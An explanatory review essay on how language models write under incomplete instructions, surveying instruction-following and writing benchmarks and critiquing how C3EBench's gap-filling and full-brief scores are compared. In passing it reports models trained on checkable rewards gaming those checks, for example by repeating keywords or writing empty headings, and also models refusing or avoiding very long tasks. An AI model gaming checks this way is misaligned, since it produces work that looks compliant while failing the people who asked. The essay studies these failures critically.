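# How well language models write when the instructions are incomplete

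## What makes a writing task under-specified?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the program solely to predict text, using a vast body of writing, which produces a base model. A base model will continue a half-written letter, but if it is given the instruction "Write to my landlord about the leak", it may only write more instructions like it, as if continuing a list of exercises. Developers therefore train it further, on instructions and on the responses people prefer, to produce an instruction-tuned model. The chatbots most people use, such as ChatGPT, are instruction-tuned models.

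A writing task is under-specified when its instructions leave out requirements that matter to the result, so that several different responses would satisfy the instructions. A fully specified task states the requirements by which someone will judge the result. Almost all real tasks fall between these extremes. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines under-specification in a prompt (the text a person gives the model) in much the same way, but adds that the possibilities left open must be inconsistent with one another. Instruction-tuned models now follow detailed writing instructions well, but people do not always provide them. *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that most of the 14 models tested on its C3EBench writing tasks struggled with one kind of under-specified task, in which the instructions were thin and the guidance lay in the surrounding text.

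### A letter with a hole in it

Suppose a tenant named Ruth has written to her landlord and lost the middle paragraph.

> Dear Mr Hale,
>
> Thank you for sorting out the boiler in March. I'm sorry to trouble you again, but there is a damp patch on the bathroom ceiling, and since Sunday it has been dripping.
>
> [missing paragraph]
>
> If neither day suits, ring me and we'll find another. I've put a bucket under it for now.
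>
> Yours, Ruth

A careful reader who is told only that a paragraph is missing can still rule out many possibilities. Ruth writes "neither day", so the missing paragraph must have offered exactly two days for somebody to come to the flat. She has just described the leak, so the paragraph doesn't need to introduce it, and a paragraph about the rent would make no sense there. A very large number of paragraphs would still fit, since they could name any two days, be any length, and take any tone from chatty to cold.

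Suppose Ruth now adds instructions one at a time. She first sets a limit of forty words, which rules out every paragraph that retells the history of the damp patch but still allows "Could you come and take a look? I'm in on Monday evening and all day Saturday." Next she explains that she wants Mr Hale to send a plumber, because last winter he came himself with a tube of sealant. This rules out asking him to take a look, but the same paragraph would still meet her instructions if it asked him to "send a plumber" instead.

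Ruth then adds the content points: the days are Tuesday afternoon and Thursday morning, and the water is close to the light fitting. These exclude nearly everything a stranger could have written, since a stranger could only have guessed the two days by luck. But they still allow "Send a plumber on Tuesday afternoon or Thursday morning. The water is near the light fitting and I will hold you liable for any damage." So Ruth also specifies the tone. She likes Mr Hale and hopes to stay in the flat, so the message shouldn't threaten him.

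Many different paragraphs would still meet Ruth's instructions. One might open with "could you" and another with "would you mind", and one might mention the light fitting before the days. Ruth would accept any of them, so she has nothing left to specify.

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) defines ambiguity by comparing two sets of responses. *H* is the set that satisfies the stated requirements, and *H\** is the set the requester would actually accept. A task is ambiguous when *H* contains all of *H\** and other responses as well. Each requirement the requester adds shrinks *H* towards *H\**. On this definition, a task with many good answers need not be under-specified. For example, a request for a limerick about a cat is fully specified if the requester would be happy with any limerick about a cat. The degree of under-specification also depends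 on who is asking, because the same words can leave a wide gap between *H* and *H\** for a fussy person and none for an easy-going one.

### Instruction and information

Short instructions often come with little information, but not always. Ruth's letter has almost no instruction but a fair amount of information, all of it in the context, meaning text given to the model that is not itself an instruction. A one-line essay request has little of either. *CollabLLM* (2025) gives an example in its directions for a model that plays a human user. The model is told to type "Please generate an essay on climate change" instead of asking for a 500-word essay on the impact of climate change over the last decade, with references.

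| | Little or no context | Rich context |
|---|---|---|
| **Short instruction** | The one-line request for a climate essay | Ruth's letter with the gap marked |
| **Detailed instruction** | The same essay with length, period and references | Ruth's letter with length, purpose, content points and tone |

In gap-filling, which papers also call cloze, infilling, inpainting or completion, a model writes a missing passage using the text on both sides. In the English part of C3EBench, the gap-filling instruction is 19 tokens long and comes with about 950 tokens of surrounding text on average. When Feng and colleagues ask for a whole piece from a brief, the instruction averages 67 tokens and there is no surrounding text. Gap-filling is therefore less specified if we count only the instruction, but far more specified if we also count the surrounding text. A comparison between the two tasks changes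 both the length of the instruction and the amount of surrounding text.

Context can narrow what a model should write even without instructions. Donahue, Lee and Liang (2020), in *Enabling Language Models to Fill in the Blanks*, treat continuation (writing what comes next from the preceding text alone) as gap-filling with the gap at the end. A model that predicts the next word can use only the text before that word, so they put the whole text with its blank first and the missing words after it. They then measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. For hidden sentences in short stories, the small GPT-2 model had a perplexity of 18.3 when given only the earlier text and 15.6 when given the text on both sides. GPT-2 is very old by the standards of this field, but the later text clearly helped it predict the missing sentences.

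Kobalczyk and colleagues also separate requirements from context. In their scheme, only a requirement can rule out a response, while context makes some of the permitted responses preferable to others. That division seems too sharp for writing. "Neither day" is context, but it is about as firm as an order in ruling out a paragraph that offers one of the days.

Missing instructions and missing information also do different damage, at least in work outside writing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to do multi-step work. They made the goal, context or constraints vague, or removed them, and tested five recent models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4. Gaps in the goal reduced the share of runs that finished the task by 57 percentage points. When the context had gaps, agents used about 66,600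 more tokens per run without succeeding more often, perhaps because they were searching for the right data. When the constraints had gaps, agents finished almost as often as before, but the share of runs that followed the rules fell by 73 percentage points. The sizes of these effects will not carry over to a task like writing a letter, which has no access rules to break.

### Why a requirement goes missing

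Whether a stranger can work out each of Ruth's unstated wishes depends on why she left it out. Some requirements go unstated because the context implies them. Here, the context implies that the paragraph offers two days, and it almost implies a friendly tone, since Ruth opens with thanks and an apology. Other requirements are known only to the requester, so a stranger couldn't infer Tuesday and Thursday even by reading carefully. Some choices are open because the requester doesn't care about them, such as whether the plumber or the light fitting comes first.

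A model can infer only what the context implies. If it writes "Monday evening and Saturday" for days the user never gave, it has guessed wrong without misreading anything, and it might have done better to ask or leave a blank. People seem to run into this constantly. *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild* (Mysore, Das and colleagues, 2025) examined sessions in which users added material to a model's draft, and found that they overwhelmingly supplied things only they were likely to know. They added skills and past encounters to CVs, cover letters and clinical notes, and personal stories to emails, letters and speeches.

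Guessing sometimes works. Kobalczyk and colleagues note that training on people's preferences pushes a model towards what the average person would like, which works well for a typical requester but badly for an unusual one. A model that wasn't given Ruth's letter would probably write a polite repair request, and Ruth would probably be pleased. But the model would be guessing from what tenants usually want, and it would make the same guess for a tenant who was preparing to sue.

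Not every case fits neatly under one of the three reasons. Yang and colleagues use the example of a travel assistant whose developer never told it to mention visas. The developer may not have cared, but they think it at least as likely that the developer overlooked the requirement, because it matters only when someone plans a trip abroad. Still, the assistant can infer that visas matter when a traveller asks for a week in China, if it combines the request with ordinary knowledge of borders. The omission probably belongs with what the context implies, as long as "context" means the text as a well-informed reader would understand it.

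A harder case is a requester who does not yet know what to specify. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of queries that three junior researchers had put to a research agent, and compared the first and last versions of the queries the researchers had reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 of the 203 pairs, the last version included something the first did not. Of those 176, 45% added scope, such as a period or a place, 33% added a preference about the answer, and 37% added terminology, meaning the technical name for something. The researchers may have left out some of those terms to save typing. They may have learned others from the answer, in which case they could not have supplied them in reply to a clarifying question at the start.

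### How a response gets a score

Researchers often evaluate writing by comparing it with a reference text, usually the human original. For Ruth's letter, that would be the paragraph she lost. But a good response may share no words with the reference. Donahue and colleagues give the example "She ate leftover pasta for lunch", where "a sandwich" would fill the gap just as well as "leftover pasta" without one word in common. They therefore rejected measures of word overlap for this task.

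The usual alternative is a rubric, a written scale with criteria such as two days offered, a plumber requested, under forty words, and friendly. Human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers often have an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' responses, apply the rubric. Wen and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. They gave research agents a shortened query but had the judge score the answer by the standards for the complete one, so an agent could lose marks over a requirement it had never seen. They did this deliberately, to measure how far the answer met the original need. Such a score reflects both what the agent wasn't told and how well it wrote. It also depends on what the judge knows. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) found in *Contextualized Evaluations* that giving judges the missing context could reverse which of two models was judged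 better.

### How often people leave requirements out

Malaviya and colleagues also made the most direct count of under-specified queries. They drew 3,580 queries from five collections that researchers use to test models. Of these, 2,500 came from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers. They then had GPT-4o label each query, allowing more than one label. It marked 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective, 18% as incomplete and 2% as ambiguous.

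The 76% figure is the most likely to mislead, because it counts a query as open-ended if it allows several detailed responses, which the limerick request also does. A second test is a better guide. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each judged whether a query needed more context before anyone could answer it, and all three agreed that 1,881 queries (53%) did. The details most often worth asking about included length, format, tone, level of detail, the intended audience and the user's own expertise. When human annotators checked a sample, they rated about three-quarters of the models' follow-up questions as important, so the models probably asked slightly too often. Most of the published examples are questions, such as whether coffee is good for you, so the share of writing tasks that need more context could be higher or lower.

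The evidence on writing comes from chat logs. Mysore and colleagues studied 250,000 writing sessions with Bing Copilot from 2024 and 68,000 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who let researchers publish their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. The most common kinds of follow-up, such as restating the request or expanding on it, each appeared in roughly 18 to 30% of sessions. But the study included only sessions with at least one follow-up, so these figures leave out people who were satisfied with the first response or gave up after it.

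They also looked at one conversation at a time, and much of the rewording happens across conversations. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) traced how WildChat users revised their story requests, and in 94% of cases the earlier version was in a different conversation. Additions to the prompt outnumbered removals by about three to one, though outright changes were more common than either. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) reproduces one user's successive prompts for a time-travel story. Forty-three minutes after the first version, the user sent a longer one in which the heroine prevents her mother's forced marriage, the murder mystery has a solution and the two leads are falling for each other. It also asked for some dialogue. This user did what Ruth did, perhaps without knowing at the start that any of it was missing.

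Many people write long briefs when they care about the result. In the same logs, Deshmukh and colleagues found 275,635 story prompts with a median length of 114 words, and a quarter ran past 300. The true median is lower because they had already discarded every prompt under 20 words. Students do something similar on a smaller scale. In *Human-AI collaboration or obedient and often clueless AI in instruct, serve, repeat* (2025), which covers 122 conversations by 49 students, 89% of prompts contained an instruction and 84% specified something further about it. Only 39% of prompts supplied context, but 83% of conversations included some, so most students gave the background at some point and did not repeat it.

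None of these researchers could ask the users which responses they would have accepted, so nobody can say how often *H* was really larger than *H\**. At work, at least, a one-line request with nothing attached does not seem to be typical. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that writing was the most common work-related use of the chatbot. According to Harvard's summary of the study, writing made up 40% of work messages as of June 2025, and about two-thirds of those asked ChatGPT to edit, criticise or summarise existing text. Those users may have written very short instructions, but they had a text to send with them.

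## How well do models write when the requirements are stated?

The forty-word limit is the easiest to check of the requirements Ruth added to her letter, because a program can count words but can't reliably determine whether a paragraph sounds friendly. The standard tests of instruction-following developed around requirements like the word limit, since a program gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing to run.

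### Requirements a program can check

The best-known of these tests is IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes it as about 500 prompts, each with one or more instructions drawn from 25 types, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning the word "AI" at least three times.

IFEval soon became too easy to separate good models from weak ones. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) pointed out that even some very small models scored above 80%. They concluded that most models had become good at IFEval's 25 types of requirement, but not at following precise instructions in general. So they wrote IFBench, which attaches 58 new types of requirement to 300 requests from real chat users. Some of these requirements are odd, such as using two statements for every question or writing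 every tenth word in French. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50%.

Newer models do much better. In late November 2026, Grok 4.3 had the top score, 83.3%, on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a ranking by an independent testing firm. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 followed with 82.9%. Some of this rise may come from targeted practice, because Pyatkin and colleagues also released similar training exercises.

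The same requirements are harder to meet when they are spread across a conversation. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen et al., 2026) took most of IFBench's requirement types and scattered one to three requirements over four to ten user messages. The model wrote only the last response, which had to meet all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 14 models, did this in 48.4% of tasks, and the average was 25.1%. Most of the open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, which lowered the average. Turning it on raised one of them, Qwen3.5 27B, from 22.3% to 37.6%.

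Xu and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had met every requirement in at least one of eight attempts. So the strongest models probably scored low more because they are unreliable than because they can't do the tasks.

They also tested requirements about meaning, such as keeping to a tone, playing a character or staying on a subject. The models met 90.6% of these individual requirements, compared with 37.5% of the format requirements. An LLM judge decided whether most of the meaning requirements were met, and changing the judge moved a model's score by about seven points, far too little to explain the gap. The format requirements were deliberately awkward, such as putting a given word at an exact position, and few people writing to a landlord would want anything like them.

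### Length

Length is the countable requirement writers care about most often, and models have long been bad at meeting it. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o included the required keywords 98% of the time when that was its only instruction, but it produced the required number of sentences 73% of the time.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, made the most thorough study of length. They took 360 tasks in English and Chinese, including summaries, stories and answers to open questions. They combined each with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words, and worded each length as "equal to", "at most" or "at least", which gave 10,800 prompts. For an exact length, they calculated the deviation *D*, which is the actual length minus the requested length, divided by the requested length. The score was then:

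- 100 × e^(5*D*) if the text was too short
- 100 × e^(−2*D*) if it was too long or exactly right

If Ruth had asked for exactly 40 words, a paragraph of 36 words would score 61 and one of 44 words would score 82. Zhang and colleagues penalised short texts more heavily because a reader can always cut a long one.

Of the 26 models, 23 averaged below 60 on exact lengths. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, at 75.4. Models did much better on upper limits, where 19 scored above 90. Scores fell as the requested length grew, and no model consistently scored above 40 at 4,096 words or more. At 8,192 words, more than a tenth of responses on average stopped early, refused the task or avoided it in some other way.

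Models seem to miss length requirements partly because they miscount their own words. Zhang and colleagues had each model add a word count to the end of its text. Models tended to exceed short length requirements while reporting fewer words than they had written, and to fall short of long ones while reporting more. A model that reasons before answering can draft a short text, count the words and try again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this, which helped somewhat with short texts but not with those of several thousand words.

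All of these models date from early 2025 or before. The best models now have little trouble keeping short texts to a requested length. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Kimi-K2.6 and Gemma-4-31B kept all their image critiques within the requested range of 50 to 150 words. When the prompt gave no range, the models in that study wrote three to seven times as much as people did.

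### Long texts and long lists of requirements

LongGenBench, a test from 2024, measures how well models write texts of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens with particular content in particular places, much as someone might ask for a year-long diary with a birthday in the twentieth week. According to Kutomanov's review, Qwen2-72B wrote 94.3% of the prescribed parts at the shorter length but met only 24.0% of the requirements tied to particular places. At 32,000 tokens it wrote only 66.2% of the parts. Across the models, adherence started to decline after about 4,000 tokens, and around 45% of the long responses degenerated into repetition.

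Qwen2-72B is now an old model. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) found that most models fell short on stories beyond about 10,000 tokens or 50 sections, but it also relied partly on old models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence in *LIFT*. They gave models a topic and an outline, with separate requirements for each section. In one task, the model had to write about the Ice Hockey World Championships, with the history section in German, an account of the first official tournament, and the word "tournament" at least three times. A program checked the countable requirements and an LLM judge checked the content.

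The score was a weighted share of the requirements met, so a response could miss a few and still score high. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96, Kimi K3 0.95 and Claude Opus 4.8 0.90, although some documents had dozens of requirements. These results are far better than Qwen2-72B's, but the longer outlines had only about nine sections to fill, so the documents were probably much shorter than 16,000 tokens.

The same models did worse when Goldstein and colleagues removed the outline and applied every requirement to the whole document. GPT-5.5 fell to 0.71 and Kimi K3 to 0.84, even though these tasks had far fewer requirements. This may be because a model can break a document-wide rule in any sentence, but a rule for one section only in that section.

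The number of rules also matters. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules appeared in every prompt, including a word range, a fixed number of paragraphs and an exact closing sentence. The others required or banned particular words. This table gives the percentage of essays that followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
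|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 75 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92 | 83 | 31 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 59 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 73 | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 59 | 35 | 9 | 1 |

Some of this fall happens simply because more rules give a model more chances to break one. A model that keeps each rule 97% of the time, with its mistakes spread at random, will follow every rule in 74% of essays when there are ten rules but in only 9% when there are eighty. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with fewer requirements: as they went from one to three, the share of fully successful responses fell from 33.4% to 12.5%, while the chance of meeting any single requirement hardly changed.

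Having more rules to break doesn't fully explain Eliav's results. If Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably with forty rules as it did with ten, about 77% of its essays would have followed all forty. Only 24% did. Either the model lost track of some rules or the rules interfered with each other, since every required word had to fit within the same word range. Yang and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as they added requirements to a prompt. But a person who wants a cover letter will rarely state forty rules, and with ten the better models nearly always succeed.

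### Full briefs for real kinds of writing

The tests so far mostly use requirements that are easy to check. In *WritingBench*, Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025) tried to get closer to what people ask for at work. They had two language models invent simple requests in 100 fields, from legal opinions to advertising, and then add requirements such as a tone suitable for children, a conference template, a 500-word limit, the viewpoint of an experienced teacher or specific financial figures to discuss. Thirty annotators collected source documents for the requests, and five experts removed or repaired the unrealistic ones. This left 1,239 requests, many with long documents attached. As in the outline-based and full-brief tasks in C3EBench, the model has instructions to work from and does not have to deduce the task from a gap.

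A single rubric would suit such different tasks badly, so Wu and colleagues had a language model write five criteria for each request. A judge then scored the response from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and these scores were averaged. To test the method, they asked trained annotators to choose between pairs of responses to 300 requests. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, the tailored criteria matched the annotators' choices 87% of the time, compared with 65% for one fixed set of criteria.

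DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, with 8.55, followed by Qwen-Max with 8.37 and ChatGPT-4o with 8.16. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their scores are hard to interpret on their own. After extra training on writing examples, a small Qwen model rose from 7.43 to 8.49, almost level with DeepSeek-R1. It may have become a much better writer or learned what the judge rewards.

Judges can also be too generous about stated requirements. Kutomanov reports that *When Instructions Multiply* gave models ten instructions at once, and that a judge model found that 65.7% of responses met them all, while a program found that only 21.3% did. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring is less precise when a request sets complicated length requirements.

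In WritingBench, models were better at meeting the brief's stated requirements than at producing worthwhile content. On requests that specified a format, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.5 on the format criteria but 7.7 on all five criteria together, and ChatGPT-4o scored 8.9 and 8.2. The stronger models showed the same pattern for style and, to a lesser degree, for length. The remaining criteria mostly concerned content, such as the depth of the writing and its use of the source documents.

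### Why compliance is not quality

A response can pass a check on its requirements without answering the request. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that must never use the same word twice. A list of unrelated words would pass the check but be useless as a recipe. They ran into this problem when they trained models by rewarding responses that met requirements a program can check. One model's score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. But when GPT-4.1 judged how well the responses answered the underlying requests, ignoring the added requirements, it rated them lower than responses from before the training. In an extreme case, the prompt set a maths problem about a flower shop and required certain keywords, and the response just repeated the keywords in bold type.

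Goldstein and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a small Qwen model on the same sort of exercise. It came to earn the maximum reward while its typical response shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and later to 18. Some responses were section headings with nothing under them. This didn't happen when the reward also depended on the content. Both experiments show that compliance can improve while the writing gets worse, but they used small models and a deliberately narrow reward, so they don't show that commercial models have the same fault.

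Professional writers find many problems in prose that breaks no stated rule. For *Can AI Writing Be Salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) hired professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The writers largely agreed about what was wrong, and their complaints fell into seven types, including clichés and unnecessary explanation. None of the three models wrote better than the others. A paragraph full of clichés can still have the right length, subject and format, and few people would think to put "no clichés" in a brief.

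Over-explaining appears in newer models too. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 published human stories with stories that five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, wrote from the same premises. The models' stories explained their themes more and were more likely to have tidy, single-threaded plots, while the human stories left characters' choices more morally ambiguous and moved around more in time. These differences are not necessarily defects, and some readers like a tidy plot. But the models repeatedly made similar choices to one another, even though the prompts had not specified them.

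Lifting a length limit doesn't make the content good either. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, GPT-6 Astra had a weighted rubric score of 0.485 when its briefs were limited to 3,000 words. Without the limit, it wrote about three times as much, and its score rose to only 0.562.

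## Can scores on different writing tasks be compared?

In C3EBench, the strongest models scored about 7.5 out of 10 when they wrote a whole piece from a brief, but only about 4.5 when they filled a gap from the surrounding text. Feng and colleagues concluded that models rely too heavily on explicit instructions. But the judge, GPT-5.2, used a different rubric for each task, and the rubrics set different standards, so the drop alone doesn't show that the models were worse at filling gaps.

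### The four rubrics

C3EBench also has an outline task, in which the model expands a detailed outline into a full text, and an editing task, in which it revises a draft in response to a critique. This table paraphrases what the judge was supposed to reward on each task.

| Task | Highest scores | Around 6 | 4–5 | 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-filling | 8–10: better than the reference | 6–7: as good as the reference or slightly better, and completely fluent | Below par: the meaning is right but the wording is awkward | Significant errors, such as breaks in logic |
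| Full brief | 8–10: exceptional creativity or depth | 6–7: meets the instructions fully, in smooth prose | Follows the instructions superficially | Serious language problems or the wrong format |
| Outline | 9–10: covers the outline perfectly, in infectious prose | 7–8: follows the outline accurately, with clear logic; 6: equal to the sample | Stiff logic, or one or two minor details missing | Strays badly from the outline, or the wrong genre |
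| Editing | No description | No description | No description | No description |

In gap-filling, a model has to write as well as the reference, usually a professional's work, to score 6. With a full brief, it can score 6 or 7 by following the instructions and writing smooth prose. The full-brief rubric labels 6 the "baseline" but doesn't specify a text that would earn it.

The gap-filling rubric also has no obvious score for a very common kind of response, a paragraph that fits the context and reads smoothly but is plainer than the original. Such a paragraph isn't awkward enough for a 4 or 5, or good enough for a 6. A judge would probably give it a 4 or 5, because the rubric labels that band sub-par. The people who checked the judge's work had a clearer scale, on which the reference was worth 4 out of 5 and a response that suited the context but was less good than the reference earned a 3,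 which counted as a pass.

### The same paragraph under two rubrics

Suppose the paragraph missing from Ruth's letter to her landlord read as follows.

> I got up on a chair with a torch, and the drip is a hand's width from the light, so I'm brushing my teeth in the dark. Could you send a plumber this time instead of using more sealant? I'm in on Tuesday afternoon and Thursday morning.

A model that has only the rest of the letter fills the gap with this.

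> Would you be able to send someone to have a look at it? I'm at home on Wednesday afternoon and Saturday morning.

The model did well with the information it had. Its paragraph offers two days, as "neither day" requires, and matches Ruth's politeness. But the judge has to compare it with Ruth's own paragraph, which is funnier and includes the worrying detail about the light. The model's paragraph is clearly weaker, so it gets a 4 or a 5.

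Suppose Ruth had instead given these instructions: "Write two polite sentences asking my landlord to send someone about the leak, and offer him two days." The same paragraph would follow them fully, in smooth prose, and would score a 6 or a 7. That is about two points higher for identical text, and the drop in C3EBench is about three points.

This doesn't prove that the rubrics account for two-thirds of the drop. A language model may not apply a rubric so literally, and the judge was probably given a reference text for full briefs too. When Feng and colleagues removed the reference, the judge's agreement with human raters on that task fell from 92% to 56%. If the judge could compare the plain paragraph with Ruth's original, it might have marked the paragraph down under either rubric.

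The scores on the outline task suggest that the judge did not hold models to the standard of the reference text when it could also reward them for following the outline. The rubric for this task defines a 6 as "equal to the sample". Qwen3-8B, a small model, averaged 6.14, and GPT-5.2 averaged 7.89. Taken literally, Qwen3-8B's score would mean that it writes slightly better than the professionals who wrote the samples. This conflicts with a blind comparison of the human texts with responses from three models, including GPT-4o, in which experts preferred a model's response in only 10.5% of cases. The judge probably gave 7s and 8s to texts that followed the outline accurately, as its rubric also told it to do.

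The judge agreed with human preferences on 88% of gap-filling pairs, but this doesn't show that its scores can be compared across tasks. Both responses in each pair are on the same task, so a judge that took three points off every gap-filling response would agree with people just as often.

### Choosing the best passage

The choice of gaps may also have raised the standard. Feng and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to help select them, prompting it to find the "Golden Segment", the continuous passage with the best writing in the piece. The passage had to make up 20% to 50% of the text, and the qualities to look for included sophisticated vocabulary, evocative imagery and unexpected narrative turns.

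Most writers are uneven, so the best passage in an article is better than the author's usual work. Suppose a reader scores every passage in an article, and the average is 6 and the best is 8. If a judge treats the best passage as a 6 and lowers every other score by the same amount, the author's average passage gets a 4. A model that writes as well as the author usually does would also get a 4 instead of a 6. This doesn't happen with a full brief, because the reference is the whole piece, including its weaker paragraphs.

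Unexpected turns are a particular problem because the text before them gives readers few clues. But the prompt also required the passage to be integral to the argument or plot, so later paragraphs are likely to refer back to it, which should make the gap easier to fill.

The prompt probably affected the English gaps more than the Chinese ones, which make up 200 of the 350. The missing passage averages about 30% of an English text but only about 17% of a Chinese one, so at least some of the Chinese gaps must be shorter than the prompt allowed, and annotators may have chosen them in some other way.

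### An anecdote nobody could guess

Even a gap chosen at random may contain something that only the text's author could have supplied. Feng and colleagues give the example of a Chinese article about innovation. Its first section covers the growth of research spending, spaceflight and deep-sea exploration. The second section begins with the gap, and the text resumes with "There are many more stories like this." The article then discusses China's struggle to move from imitating technology to inventing it, and the foreign restrictions that have held it back. A careful reader can infer that the gap contains a story, probably about dependence on foreign technology.

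In the missing passage, foreign sellers around 1960 asked for three kilograms of gold, or six tonnes of prawns, for a three-kilogram set of bearings for a precision machine tool. China had to import the bearings until it developed its own. The author draws two lessons from this, about self-reliance and about a world economy in which rich countries at the centre draw wealth from poor ones at the edge.

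A writer couldn't infer bearings, 1960 or prawns from the text around the gap. The author calls the story a classic, so a well-read writer might know it, but would have no particular reason to choose it. A story about an imported turbine would serve the argument just as well. The rubric required the judge to compare quality, so the judge might have given the turbine story full credit. But the rubric labelled the original the "Reference Answer", which could encourage a judge to treat any other story as wrong.

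The author had a real price to report for the turbine, but the model has to either invent a striking one and risk stating something false, or stay vague and write a duller paragraph. This gap takes up only about an eighth of the article, so the prompt for the best passage may not have selected it.

Other references look easy to match. One of the English examples comes from an essay on Sherry Turkle's book *Alone Together*. In the simplified version that Feng and colleagues print, the missing passage begins: "Human beings are social creatures. As such, socializing is a common phenomenon." Most current models could write something at least as good. If models also scored about 4.5 on gaps like this one, brilliant or unguessable originals could not explain that score. To test those explanations, it would help to compare the score for each gap with ratings of how good and how predictable the original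 was.

The original author can't serve as a human baseline, because the person who wrote about the bearings knew what the article was for and could adjust the later paragraphs to fit the story. A fair comparison would need a second professional who had only the surrounding text, but Feng and colleagues did not score any human writer on the same gaps. Such writers might also average 4.5, in which case the low scores would show only that authors know more about their own articles than other writers do.

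### The editing task

C3EBench contains something close to a paired test, in which models would write the same passages with and without being told what was wanted. To build the editing task, Feng and colleagues took passages that a model had written to fill gaps and prepared a critique of each one, with help from Gemini 3 Pro. The critics could see the original passage, and Gemini was prompted to steer the draft towards it without mentioning that it existed. The critique therefore made some of the unstated requirements explicit.

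In one example, the draft attributes California's health care crisis to social and economic causes and mentions cuts caused by budget shortfalls. The critique recommends adding specific figures, such as the size of the deficit, which the original passage puts at $35 billion in 2003 and $41 billion in 2010. The critique would show a model that the passage needed a figure but would not supply it.

Models scored about three points higher on editing than on gap-filling. GPT-5.2 scored 7.50 on editing and 4.53 on gap-filling, and Qwen3-Max scored 7.71 and 4.32. The two tasks used different rubrics, so this difference is not good evidence that models can write such passages once told what to aim for.

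The editing rubric, as printed, doesn't define its scores. The judge considers whether the revision carries out the critique, whether it shows instead of tells, and how precise its imagery is. The judge also compares the revision with the reference, but the reference has no fixed score. A model could get a 7 for following the critique with a passage that would get a 5 on the gap-filling rubric, so we can't tell how much of the three-point rise came from better writing.

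The Chinese references also differ in length, averaging 982 characters for editing and 422 for gap-filling, so the two tasks can't use the same set of gaps. The English references are close in length, at 419 tokens for editing and 409 for gap-filling. But the English editing task supplies only about 406 tokens of material on average, which is too little to hold a draft, a critique and the text on both sides of the gap. When editing, the models probably had a draft to improve but much less context than in gap-filling.

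Another team could remove the largest of these problems with little effort, because Feng and colleagues have released their code and data. The team could have models revise the English drafts and score both versions with the gap-filling rubric. If scores rose from 4.5 for the drafts to nearly 6 for the revisions, the critiques would have helped a great deal.

Different rubrics can't fully explain the C3EBench results. GLM-4.7 scored almost as high as Grok 4 on full briefs (7.17 to 7.39) but much lower on gap-filling (2.62 to 4.42). Both models filled the same gaps and were scored with the same rubric. Gap-filling therefore revealed a difficulty that the full briefs did not, though it could be as simple as a model repeating the surrounding text instead of adding to it.

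### A benchmark with the opposite ranking

A second benchmark, from largely the same team, treats gap-filling as the easiest kind of writing task. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HoWToBench*, gave ten models 1,302 writing instructions in Chinese, divided into three levels:

- **Completion** (379 instructions). Annotators removed up to ten paragraphs from a text, and the model had to replace them. The surrounding text averaged about 2,000 characters and the missing part about 430.
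- **Guided writing** (456). The model wrote a whole piece from a brief and further details, which for fiction covered the plot, characters, theme and style.
- **Open writing** (467). The model received only a brief of about 90 characters, with the genre, the topic, a one-sentence summary and a length.

The HoWToBench team expected tasks to become harder as the model received less material, so they expected writing from a short brief to be harder than filling in a blank. C3EBench treats a very similar brief as the well-specified task, because it contains more detail about what to write than the instruction "fill in the blank" does. The rankings are opposite because C3EBench counts only the instructions, while HoWToBench also counts the surrounding text.

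The models date from 2024 and early 2025. These are their scores out of 10.

| Model | Completion | Guided | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.10 | 6.15 | 6.06 |
| o3-mini | 6.16 | 5.80 | 5.69 |
| GPT-4o | 6.60 | 5.61 | 5.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.55 | 5.76 | 5.43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.43 | 5.53 | 5.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.44 | 5.52 | 5.31 |
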